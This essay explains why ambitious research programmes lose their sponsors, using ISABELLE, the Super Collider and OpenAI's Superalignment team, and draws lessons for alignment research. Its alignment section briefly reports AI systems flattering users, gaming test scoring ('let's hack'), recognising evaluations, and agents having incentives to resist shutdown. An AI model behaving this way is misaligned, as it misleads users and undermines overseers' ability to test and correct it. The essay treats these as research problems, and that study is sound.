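# Why ambitious technical research programmes lose their coalitions, and what alignment agendas can learn

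## What a research coalition is and how a programme can lose it

Some technical goals need many people, many years and more money than any one laboratory has. Examples include particle accelerators, national computing projects and long efforts to work out what happens inside neural networks. Such programmes depend on outside support. A government, company or foundation pays, scientists commit part of their careers, and politicians or executives defend the budget each year. Many programmes end early, often when nobody has shown the goal to be impossible. In at least one well-documented case, the engineers had already solved the problem that had held them up for years. Why do programmes end while their technical goal is still possible?

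Research programmes lose their coalitions in large part because their supporters back them for different reasons, and those reasons change at different speeds. A programme can lose its support long before it runs out of ideas. This matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because alignment research also consists of long programmes with distant and uncertain results.

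### One programme, three reasons

A research programme is a funded effort by many people, over several years, to reach one stated technical goal. Suppose a country starts a ten-year programme to build a battery that can store summer electricity until winter. The energy ministry pays for it because it wants to import less gas. University chemists join because they want to study the new materials the battery needs. A member of parliament votes for it because the test plant will be in a town that has lost its steelworks.

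The ministry is a sponsor, which is anyone who can end a programme by withholding money, computing power or legal authority. The chemists cannot end the programme by decree, but they can leave it. The ministry, the chemists, the member of parliament and any future users form the coalition, which is the group of sponsors, researchers, users and political allies whose combined support keeps the programme going. When the ministry asked parliament for approval, it cited gas imports. The reason sponsors heard at the start is called the founding rationale.

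Suppose gas becomes cheap in the fourth year. The ministry keeps paying, but its officials now ask for a battery small enough to export. The chemists find the small version dull, and several move to other work. The member of parliament retires, and the successor cares more about a motorway. The budget still passes each year, so little seems wrong from outside. This is coalition drift, a gradual change in who supports a programme or what they want from it, while its name stays the same. If the ministry stops paying in year six, the winter battery will still be as feasible as it was in year one.

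Political scientists use a closely related term, "coalitional drift". *A Race for the Regs*, a study of how the US Congress sets deadlines for federal agencies, uses it for the risk that when lawmakers give an agency broad powers, a later coalition will inherit those powers and may want something else from them. The study predicts that lawmakers will respond by pushing agencies to settle policy before an election changes who is in charge. An agency can finish a regulation within one term of office, but a large collider takes longer to build, so research programmes can seldom use the same remedy.

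Aramis, a French project for an automated "personal rapid transit" system in Paris, was a real case with troubles similar to the battery's. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Journey More Important than its Destination*, politicians imposed modifications and finance ministers imposed design compromises to suit the funding, until the French government ended the project in 1987. The sociologist Bruno Latour wrote a book that investigates the case like a murder and finds no killer. According to Wikipedia's *Aramis, or the Love of Technology*, he argues that the people involved failed to sustain the project "through negotiation and adaptation to a changing social situation". That somewhat understates the finance ministers' responsibility, since a sponsor, unlike an engineer, can end a programme alone. But it does explain why people who look for a single fatal decision often fail to find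 one.

### Technical failure, loss of support and deliberate closure

A programme ends in technical failure when its goal turns out to be out of reach. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where a proof can settle whether a goal is achievable. In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to show by elementary means that mathematics contains no contradictions, and Kurt Gödel's theorems of 1931 showed that the plan could not work as Hilbert had stated it. Engineering failures are rarely this conclusive, because a magnet that fails its test this year may pass next year with a new design. Calling an engineering goal "impossible" therefore tends to mean that it can't be reached with the time and money sponsors would still give, which makes the coalition's support part of the explanation for the failure.

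A programme ends through loss of support when sponsors or other members of its coalition withdraw even though its goal is still possible. The standard example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator. Congress stopped the project in October 1993, when 14.5 miles of tunnel were complete, according to Physics Today.

In a deliberate closure, the sponsor ends a programme because something better has appeared. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory stopped on 6 February 2026. Scientific American's *The last great U.S. particle collider is no more* quotes Angelika Drees, an accelerator physicist who had worked there for 27 years, as wanting to "sit in a corner and cry", though she also said that something even better would follow. The successor, an electron-ion collider, will reuse major components of the old machine, according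 to Brookhaven's *A Smashing Success*. It will occupy the same 3.8-kilometre tunnel at an expected cost of $2.8 billion (Physics Today's *A collider conversion*, 2026), and should begin its science by the mid-2030s. The sponsor and the laboratory are moving on to the next machine together, which is a reasonable sign that a closure is deliberate in this sense.

That tunnel has an older history, and it is much harder to classify. Brookhaven built it for ISABELLE, a machine for colliding beams of protons, which physicists conceived in 1971 and the government approved in 1978. The High-Energy Physics Advisory Panel, which advises the US Department of Energy, endorsed ISABELLE in 1974 and 1975, gave it top priority in 1977, and in 1980 and 1981 urged Brookhaven to get on with it. In July 1983 the same panel recommended stopping it. By then the government had spent $200 million, as Physics Today's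 *DOE answers to Congress as it officially kills Brookhaven CBA* reported in December of that year. (CBA, for Colliding Beam Accelerator, was ISABELLE's later name.)

Serious problems with the superconducting magnets that were to steer the beams delayed the machine for years, but Brookhaven solved these technical problems before the programme ended. Robert Palmer built an alternative magnet with the laboratory's existing tools and techniques, and by the time of a congressional hearing in October 1983, eight production magnets had met every performance requirement. The historian Robert Crease, in *Quenched! The ISABELLE saga, II* (2005), says the solution came too late, after the laboratory had repeatedly missed opportunities and physicists had lost interest in the machine.

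Others pointed to competition from abroad. CERN, the European laboratory, had recently discovered the W and Z particles, and several rival machines were further along than ISABELLE, so less remained for ISABELLE to discover. Stanley Wojcicki of Stanford, who led the group of experts that advised the panel, told Congress that ISABELLE might also get in the way of a far larger collider, the future Super Collider. All 17 experts made the larger machine their highest priority, according to Physics Today's *Panel says* (1983), but they split 10 to 7 on stopping ISABELLE, after a first vote of 9 to 8.

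So the majority saw the cancellation as a deliberate closure. William Carney, the Republican congressman whose district contained the laboratory, saw it as a sponsor abandoning "a $200 million concrete doughnut". One Brookhaven physicist called it "foolhardy, shortsighted and unwarranted". People had reasons to prefer one description over another. Technical failure reflects badly on the laboratory, loss of support reflects badly on the sponsors and the colleagues who advised them, and a deliberate closure embarrasses hardly anyone.

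The causes also reinforced one another. If the magnets had worked in 1981, ISABELLE would have been two years further ahead of its rivals, and the vote might well have gone the other way. Whether the decision seems sound also depends on when it is judged. In 1983 the experts could reasonably say that they were giving up a good machine for a better one. Ten years later the better one had been cancelled too, and the same decision looked like giving up a half-built collider for nothing.

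A rough test in such disputes is whether the programme would have continued if someone had solved its main technical problem. Someone at Brookhaven did solve ISABELLE's, but the programme still ended. The most defensible reading is that ISABELLE ended because it lost support, that technical delay caused that loss, and that the promise of a better machine made the decision easier.

### Alignment and the agendas that pursue it

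Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, which is only a stand-in for what they want. A chatbot trained to produce answers that users approve of can learn to flatter them. Another AI system found weaknesses in the scoring of its programming work, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. Both examples appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

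Alignment is the work of closing this gap, so that AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than their overseers. In practice, most current research concerns behaviour. Casper and Mindermann point out that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. An alignment agenda is a research programme built on one theory of how alignment could be achieved or checked. Four kinds matter most for comparison with older programmes.

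Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it, much as an engineer might work out what a program does from its machine code. Some researchers want to reverse-engineer a network completely. Others use lighter tools on a particular safety problem, which the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* calls pragmatic interpretability. Some developers already use interpretability techniques to supplement alignment tests and to monitor models as they run, though it is unclear how often these techniques beat simpler ones.

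The mathematical theory of agents is the study of what can be proved in general about anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes one problem in this field: an agent that optimises for a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification. Once switched off, it can do nothing more for the goal. Theorists are looking for a design that lacks this incentive but is still useful.

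Scalable oversight research studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, because people cannot check work they cannot follow. One method gives the weaker overseer more computing power. In another, researchers have two capable systems debate each other, hoping each will expose the other's errors to a human judge. The overseers in these methods are often AI systems themselves, and nobody has yet verified that they are aligned.

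Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a system meets a specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only those someone has tested. Researchers hope to prove specific safety properties of AI-written code and of the software that contains an AI system. In Casper and Mindermann's assessment, these methods could not yet provide strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models as of July 2026. Even where a proof is possible, it guarantees only what somebody has managed to write into the specification.

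This work may take years to become useful, because much of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. An oversight method that works on today's models may fail on later ones, and a theorem about ideal agents may need much more work before an engineer can use it.

Success is also harder to see in alignment than in a collider project, where sponsors can watch the beam circulate. Alignment sponsors are paying to prevent harmful behaviour, and the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed the excessive flattery of its GPT-4o model, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users. Some models can also now detect when they are being tested. The evaluation group Apollo Research found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable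 evidence of alignment.

The standard also changes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay from March, reports that models are becoming better aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A supporter and a sceptic could both cite that finding at a budget meeting. They would also have trouble agreeing on who should judge, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in that field. A milestone with a measure, a threshold, a date and a judge would help, but many alignment goals don't yet have an agreed measure. Sponsors therefore have to rely on other things, such as trust in particular researchers, a run of good papers or usefulness to a product, and these can change even when nothing new has been learned about the technical goal.

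### Limits of the evidence from past programmes

Most of what we know about lost coalitions comes from case studies. Historians tend to study spectacular failures, such as a project abandoned with its tunnel half dug, rather than small programmes that quietly lost their second grant.

The bias can also run the other way. In a Niskanen Center conversation, the political scientist Eric Patashnik observed that people believe government programmes are immortal because they look at the ones that survived. He cited research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell that put the chance of a programme dying or changing form at four to five per cent a year during its first ten years, which compounds to about 34 to 40 per cent over the decade. Few of those programmes had a technical goal, so the figure can't be used to forecast what will happen to a collider or an alignment agenda, but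 it does suggest that programmes commonly die or change form early.

The same line of research provides better evidence for the importance of coalitions than any single story. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, it covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found more cuts, alterations and eliminations when control of Congress changed parties. Programme deaths also rose sharply in the first year of the Reagan administration, and it is unlikely that so many unrelated programmes all lost merit in the same year.

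Hindsight is another difficulty, because early doubts look like warnings to authors and witnesses who know how a project turned out. Crease published the second half of the ISABELLE history 22 years after that project ended, and Latour's book on Aramis also came out only after the project was over. Reports from the time partly correct for this. In 1983 Wojcicki openly listed the uncertainties of the larger collider, among them whether it could keep federal funding for a decade or more. This doubt seems prophetic now, but it applied to almost any large accelerator, including several that physicists went on to build and use.

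Finally, several causes usually act together, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects. ISABELLE had late magnets, successful rivals and a tempting successor at the same time. Its history can show that each was at work, and even how one led to another, but not how much each contributed or how often the same combination ends a programme. A list of collapses also cannot establish a warning sign. If sponsors waver in the fifth year of nearly every large programme, a wavering sponsor predicts very little, and the only way to check is to look at the programmes that lasted.

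## When sponsors' reasons change: the Superconducting Super Collider

American physicists gave up ISABELLE for a larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider. Two beams of protons would travel in opposite directions around an 87-kilometre underground ring south of Dallas and collide with a combined energy of 40 trillion electron volts (40 TeV). That was more than 20 times the energy of the country's best machine, the Tevatron at Fermilab near Chicago. About 10,000 superconducting magnets, working close to absolute zero, would bend and focus the beams.

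Physicists wanted so much energy partly because they did not know how heavy the Higgs boson would be. It was the favoured explanation for how elementary particles get their mass. A proton is also a bundle of smaller particles, so only about a tenth of its energy is available to create anything new in a collision. With 40 TeV, physicists could be fairly confident of finding the Higgs boson, or whatever else gave particles their mass, even if it was very heavy.

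### An American project

George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, encouraged physicists to "think big". Reagan approved the collider in January 1987, recalling a star quarterback's advice to "throw deep", according to the American Physical Society's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*. The original reason for building it was to restore American leadership in a field where Europe's CERN had begun to pull ahead.

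Riordan (2016), in *A bridge too far*, argues that this rationale also determined the size of the machine. Michael Riordan is a physicist and historian who worked in the Washington office of the project's contractor in 1991 and later co-wrote a history of the collider. In 1984 CERN had decided to plan for a 14 TeV collider in a tunnel it was already building. A 20 TeV American machine would not have been a big enough advance on that, so in Riordan's view the 40 TeV that physicists presented as a scientific necessity was mainly a political choice. This is a little unfair to the physicists, whose 1983 panel had suggested a range of 20 to 40 TeV before CERN settled its plans. But when Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, later proposed 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly everyone refused. Opponents were already asking why the United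 States did not simply join CERN, and a smaller machine would have made that question harder to answer.

Some supporters backed the collider for reasons other than leadership. Witnesses before Congress also cited knowledge for its own sake, jobs and commercial spin-offs, according to Time's *The 2 Billion Hole*. Jobs mattered most to the states, which submitted 43 bids to host the laboratory. Texas won in late 1988 and pledged up to $1 billion towards the cost.

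Until then, members of Congress from many states could hope that the money would come home. Jeffreys (1992), in *Super Boondoggle*, a paper against the project that the libertarian Cato Institute published, quotes a magazine's judgement that support was "nearly unanimous" before the choice of Texas. Some of the losers did turn hostile. New York's delegation resented both the lost bid and the loss of ISABELLE, as Dylla (2016), in *Tunnel Visions*, notes in a review of Riordan's book. The effect was slow, though. In June 1989, months after Texas had won, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to remove the first construction money by 330 votes to 93, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider* reported. (Riordan gives 331 to 92.)

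### The rising estimate

The Energy Department's early estimates are hard to compare, because some allowed for inflation and others left out parts of the project. *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, puts the 1984 estimate at about $4 billion. In 1987 the department told Congress that the collider would cost $5.3 billion, including inflation. By 1989 it was basing its funding requests on an estimate of $5.9 billion, and in January 1991 it adopted an official estimate of $8.25 billion.

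About $2 billion of the increase came from a redesign. The laboratory's staff had concluded that the machine might not produce collisions at the intended rate, so they widened the opening in the magnets and doubled the energy at which protons would enter the main ring. Jeffreys inferred from this that the collider Congress had approved could not have done what its promoters promised at the price they had quoted.

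Even the $8.25 billion was incomplete. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) lists about $1.2 billion in costs that the department had left out because it expected the money to come from elsewhere: about $500 million for the detectors, which would record the collisions; about $400 million for running the laboratory before the machine opened; $118 million for the department's own management; and the land and infrastructure that Texas was giving. The department's independent cost estimators had already put the full figure at about $11.8 billion in 1990, counting related spending, so opponents who spoke of an $11 billion collider in 1992 could point to a source inside the department.

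Congress had also had a warning before construction began. In *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Webre (1988) looked at the four accelerators the department had built in the 1980s. Two had come in roughly on budget, while the others had overrun by 64 and 122 per cent. Webre applied the average overrun, 46 per cent, to the department's estimate of $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars and got $6.4 billion. The method was crude, but the result was close to the 1991 estimate, which was just under $7 billion in 1990 dollars without its allowance for inflation, and somewhat less in 1988 dollars.

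Congress then added to the cost by paying more slowly than the department had planned. A one-year delay cost about $400 million, because a laboratory must pay its staff even while it waits for magnets. GAO's *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion* (1993) estimated the cost of these yearly limits at $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. When members who doubted the budget voted for less money, the total cost rose, which gave them more reason for doubt the following year.

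### Partners for a project that aimed to beat them

Riordan points out that the White House budget office had required a third of the money to come from outside the federal government. The Energy Department therefore had to persuade other governments to help pay for a machine whose stated purpose was to put American physicists ahead of theirs. It counted on $1.7 billion from abroad. By the autumn of 1992 it had received $15 million, less than one per cent of that, according to the American Institute of Physics.

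Western European governments had to pay for CERN's next collider. South Korea might have contributed $32 million, but it wanted a guarantee that it could bid to build magnets. The department refused, and the talks stalled. Some members of Congress objected to sharing the collider's technology with foreigners at all, which made sense if the project was meant to give the United States an advantage. Raddick, reporting a later discussion among people who had been involved, says that Europeans and Japanese could not tell whether the project was national or international. In 1987 New York State had proposed a site along the Canadian border. The department did not seriously consider it, and David Goldston, a congressional aide at the time, took this as a sign that the department didn't really want foreign partners.

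That left Japan, from which the department hoped to get $1.36 billion. In December 1992 Japanese officials were still studying the project's merits, according to GAO's *Foreign Contributions to Super Collider*.

### Deficits and the other physicists

Meanwhile the Cold War ended. Competition with the Soviet Union had helped justify basic physics to Congress for decades, and Goldston recalled that scientists now needed other arguments. The savings many people expected from lower military spending did not appear, and a recession widened the federal deficit, which was about $300 billion a year by 1993. That May, GAO's *Super Collider* (1993) advised Congress that the machine would bring no direct benefit to national security.

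Physicists outside the field had begun to object in public several years earlier. Before the collider they had mostly complained in private, according to Riordan, but this project was large enough to threaten their own grants. Webre had calculated that construction would take about 13 per cent of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences for five years. Pell, in *The "Opinion Splitter"*, follows the quarrel through the letters page of a physics magazine. One theorist, Robert Yaes, calculated that a $6 billion budget came to $1.5 million for each of the 4,000 members of the American Physical Society's particle division. Supporters replied that the government would provide new money, so nobody else would lose. John Waymouth, a former research director, thought this unrealistic at a time of massive deficits. Another physicist surveyed the society's members by post and found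 them evenly split.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, and several others took the argument to congressional hearings. This gave politicians who wanted to save money a respectable reason to do so. In the House debate of June 1993, Sherwood Boehlert of New York cited Nobel laureates who feared that the collider would "doom science in this country". Robert Livingston of Louisiana replied that the National Institutes of Health alone received $10 billion to $11 billion every year, so the collider could hardly be depriving the rest of science of money. Both speeches are in AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993). Livingston had a point about the totals, but physicists in other fields could still worry about their own funding even if medical research kept its budget.

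The House voted on the project at least once a year from 1989. The table combines the counts for 1989 and 1993 with those in Voteview's *101st Congress > House > Vote 453* for 1990, the APS account for 1991 and the Los Angeles Times' *Super Collider* (1992). The last row is from AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993). The question differed from vote to vote, so small changes in the counts mean little.

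| House vote | For the project | Against | Share in favour | Cost estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | 330 | 93 | 78% | $5.9 billion |
| May 1990 | 309 | 109 | 74% | $5.9 billion, under revision |
| 1991 | 251 | 165 | 60% | $8.25 billion |
| June 1992 | 181 | 232 | 44% | $8.25 billion |
| June 1993 | 150 | 280 | 35% | over $11 billion (GAO) |
| October 1993 | 143 | 282 | 34% | over $11 billion (GAO) |

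The project survived the House's 1992 vote against it because the Senate wanted to keep it. Senators had supported it by 62 to 37 in 1991, according to Voteview, and did so again by 62 to 32 in August 1992. They then got its funding into the final bill, angering the project's opponents in the House.

### The letter to Japan

After Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, tried to rescue the foreign funding by proposing that he write to the Japanese prime minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, to ask for a contribution. Riordan puts the sum at $1 billion, but the science adviser's memo of 24 February, *O'Leary Draft Letter from President Clinton to Kiichi Miyazawa* (Gibbons 1993), puts it at $1.5 billion.

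John Gibbons agreed that the money was critical. Japan would need a clear signal within weeks to include the money in its next budget, and without it the collider would be "highly vulnerable" in Congress that year. Gibbons still refused to approve the letter. The Japanese were thinking mainly about the space station, the Energy Department was cancelling other joint projects with them, and nobody had yet worked out the collider's new schedule.

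On 18 March two other White House officials, Todd Stern and John Podesta, summarised O'Leary's problem for the chief of staff. Congress would kill the collider unless its members believed that Japan would pay, and Japan would not commit itself until it was sure of the administration's support. The National Security Council objected strongly to a presidential letter, because it might suggest that the collider mattered more to Washington than Japanese help elsewhere, "such as aid to Russia". The American ambassador in Tokyo also thought a letter would be unproductive. Stern and Podesta advised against passing O'Leary's memo to the president, and according to Riordan the president never sent a letter.

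The memos show how far the sponsor's priorities had moved since 1987. Reagan had presented the collider as a matter of national leadership, and six years later Clinton's advisers ranked it below several other things they wanted from Japan. The memos do not show that Japan would have paid, or that the White House wanted the project cancelled. Gibbons proposed a different statement of support, and the security council favoured other signals to Tokyo.

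In June the House voted by almost two to one to end the project. The Senate voted again to keep it in September, by 57 to 42, though AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993) counted ten more votes against the collider than the year before. This time its opponents in the House were prepared, and on 19 October Jim Slattery of Kansas moved to send the compromise bill back to the negotiators with instructions to terminate the project. His motion passed by 282 to 143. The Senate gave way, and the final bill redirected the $640 million for construction to closing the site.

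The government had spent about $2 billion, and the project was about one-fifth complete. GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) estimates the cost of closing it at $568 million, excluding any settlement of Texas's demand for a $539 million refund.

### Four explanations

*The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasised the end of the Cold War. By 2016 Riordan's emphasis had shifted, and he used Panofsky's phrase "a bridge too far" to mean that the project was too large and expensive for any single nation to pursue mainly by itself. On this view, many of its other troubles followed from its size. A $5 billion project had to be open to every state, so the contract could not simply go to Fermilab. Senior physicists were reluctant to move to a new site in Texas, so the laboratory hired engineers from the shrinking defence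 industry, who worked in ways the physicists disliked. Riordan believes that a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension of Fermilab, would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson.

ISABELLE is a counterexample to this, because it was a smaller machine at an existing laboratory and was still cancelled. Size alone did not doom a project either, since the House spared the costlier space station by a single vote in the same week of June 1993. Riordan's thesis is stronger if it is narrowed to the claim that a project of this size needed foreign money and that its founding rationale made that money hard to get.

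Other participants put more weight on the project's bad management. In February 1993, the system that the contractor was supposed to use to track costs against the schedule still did not fully work. Its accounts showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but when GAO's auditors added the cost increases that nobody had entered, they got a deficit of $19.9 million. They also found construction 19 per cent behind schedule and 51 per cent over its planned cost, although the Energy Department replied that trends so early in a project were unreliable. At the panel Raddick reported on, Thomas Kirk, a physicist who had helped to run the project, said that the manager in charge of the magnet team had no experience with magnets.

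All this damaged the collider's reputation, but the House had already turned against it in June 1992, eight months before GAO published those findings. The Senate had the same findings in September 1993 and still voted to continue. Kirk did not think the doubled cost had killed the project, since other large physics projects had doubled in cost and been finished.

The end of the Cold War and the growth of the deficit both fit the timing of the collider's loss of support. In AIP's selection from the June 1993 debate, three of the five opponents mentioned the deficit or the national debt, and nobody on either side mentioned the Cold War. The collider's declared rival had also been Europe, which remained a rival after the Cold War. If the end of the Cold War mattered, it probably did so indirectly, by weakening the general case for expensive physics and by making aid to Russia a higher priority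 for the White House.

The opponents' own explanation was that the collider was poor value. Jeffreys argued that supporters had never shown that it was worth more than other science the same money could buy, and that they exaggerated its spin-offs. When supporters claimed some credit for medical imaging, Nicolaas Bloembergen, the president of the American Physical Society and a pioneer of magnetic resonance, replied that the credit belonged to small-scale science. Webre's figures also support the opponents' view. Joining CERN's collider would have cost the United States $0.6 billion to $1 billion, against at least $4.5 billion for building its own. CERN's machine would still have had enough energy to study the phenomena that interested physicists most, though Webre considered its design riskier. But the collider's scientific value was much the same in 1989, when 330 members voted for it,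 as in 1993. The charge of poor value may be right, but it can't explain the loss of support without the rising price or the shrinking budget.

The table helps to separate the effects of cost and the deficit. Between 1990 and 1991 the official estimate rose by 40 per cent, and support in the House fell from 74 to 60 per cent. Between 1991 and 1992 the official estimate did not change, but support fell again, to 44 per cent. The 1992 vote came a week after the House had debated a constitutional amendment to require a balanced budget. Dennis Eckart of Ohio, who led the attack on the collider, told the amendment's supporters that they now had a chance "to put our votes where our voices were". Higher unofficial estimates were circulating by then, so cost still played a part, but the timing suggests that the deficit was the main cause of that year's fall.

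Region also mattered, though people who were there disagree about how. In *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise*, Cas Milner (2017), who had worked on the collider as a physicist, blames party conflict and says that Clinton withdrew support from a project in a state that leaned to the other party. Riordan (2017), replying under the same title, says that the split was between northern industrial states and southern ones, and that Clinton did support the project, but less energetically than George H. W. Bush, who had made it a presidential priority.

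Most of this evidence suggests that the founding rationale produced a very expensive machine with few willing partners, and that the deficit then made the expense hard to defend. Bad management and the objections of other physicists made it easier for members of Congress to change their votes. Members could oppose the collider and still believe it would work. Webre had rated its design the least risky of the three machines he compared.

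### The arithmetic of yearly renewal

Congress funded the collider one year at a time. Construction funding began in fiscal year 1990 and the department planned to finish in 1999, so the project needed about ten approvals in a row.

A programme with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten years (0.9<sup>10</sup>). If the yearly chance is 95 per cent, the ten-year chance is about 60 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting the decade, the programme would need a yearly chance of almost 99 per cent. Milner writes of a project facing 20 annual funding votes. Even with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each vote, such a project would have only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving all 20.

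This calculation assumes that the years are independent and that the odds stay the same. In practice, money already spent may protect a project. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not help, but the House voted to end the project two months later. Problems such as a deficit or a bad reputation can also carry over from one year to the next. Support for the collider fell at every vote in the table, and six different percentages would appear in descending order by chance only once in 720 times.

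Programmes also differ, which makes an average misleading. Suppose half of all programmes are completely safe and the other half each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving any given year. The average chance of surviving the first year is still 90 per cent, but about 55 per cent of the programmes last ten years because the safe half is never cancelled. If every programme had a 90 per cent chance each year, only 35 per cent would last that long. The 35 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular collider, but it is a useful warning to sponsors and researchers who feel reassured about the decade by a 90 per cent chance of surviving this year.

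Yearly renewal also favours opponents, which the formula doesn't account for. The collider's critics lost in the House in 1989 and 1991, then won there in 1992 but lost in the Senate. They could try again after each defeat, while its supporters had to win every year until 1999.

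## How sponsors have withdrawn from alignment research

Congress had to vote on the Super Collider in public, so anyone can trace the project's loss of support year by year. Sponsors of alignment research mostly decide in private. Some of the largest alignment teams work inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems, where executives can close a team without a vote or a published reason. Researchers outside the companies depend heavily on a few wealthy donors. Much of the evidence about these sponsors comes from company announcements, people who resigned and anonymous staff, and is weaker than a voting record.

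### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a team to work on controlling "superintelligence", meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, and that existing alignment methods relied on human supervision, which people would not be able to provide for systems much smarter than themselves. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, with evidence that would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

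The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a vast amount of computing power ("compute") to scale up its work. The team first needed a way to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, which is the problem of scalable oversight. The team would then search the trained system for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

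A plan like this is worth little without compute, so the promise of it was probably the most important part of the announcement. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The amount OpenAI promised was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) drew on about six people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. The South China Morning Post had another version in 2023, reporting that OpenAI would give a fifth of the power "it has secured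 over the next four years", which sounds like a share of a growing total.

The table compares these readings. One unit is the amount of computation that OpenAI's July 2023 compute could do in a year. The last row assumes, purely for illustration, that the company's total compute doubles every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Team's compute in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
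| 20% each year | 20% | 80% |
| 5% each year | 5% | 20% |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 20% |
| 20% of a total that doubles every year | 20% | 300% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the summer of 2026 and still have kept its promise. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could in principle have counted other teams' work toward the promise.

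In practice the team drew its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which the leadership reassessed every quarter. A four-year plan therefore needed 16 allocations, compared with about ten for the Super Collider. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but Kahn's sources said that the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

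Everyone Kahn spoke to agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. Five sources said that its problems with compute got worse after the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company, though he did not formally leave until May. His absence left the team with no one influential enough to argue successfully for its share. Another source objected that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

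The two accounts are partly compatible, because a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse, but they suggest different explanations for the team's end. If the team was short of compute from July 2023, OpenAI was withholding it while Sutskever was still chief scientist, and the pledge may never have been more than an aspiration. If the serious trouble began in November, the team lost its sponsor's support mainly because it lost its advocate. Leike complained when he resigned that the team had been "sailing against the wind" over "the past few months", which fits the majority's account but does not rule out the other. All of this comes from people who knew the team's work, and the executives who refused the requests have not given their side.

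Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team of about 25 remaining members, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and had started weeks earlier.

OpenAI almost certainly broke its promise on the first two readings in the table. On the third, it technically had until 2027, but it closed the team in the first year, so it could hardly claim to have been saving the team's compute for the fourth. It could have given the compute to other teams working on the same problem, but there is no public evidence that it did. The pledge specified a number and a period, but there was no agreed measure and nobody to check it, so even a serious breach was hard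 to prove.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike in a joint post. They said that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns and stressed rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful ones safe. A reasonable argument for that preference is that researchers can test a method on a model that exists, while a method for superintelligence may rest on wrong guesses about what superintelligence will be like. Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought worries about superintelligence were exaggerated.

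But in July 2023 OpenAI had described the new team as an addition to its existing safety work on current models. It added the team because it expected methods for current models to stop working on much smarter ones. By May 2024 nobody at OpenAI had publicly refuted that argument or shown that the four-year goal was out of reach. As with the collider, the sponsor's priorities had changed while the technical question was still open.

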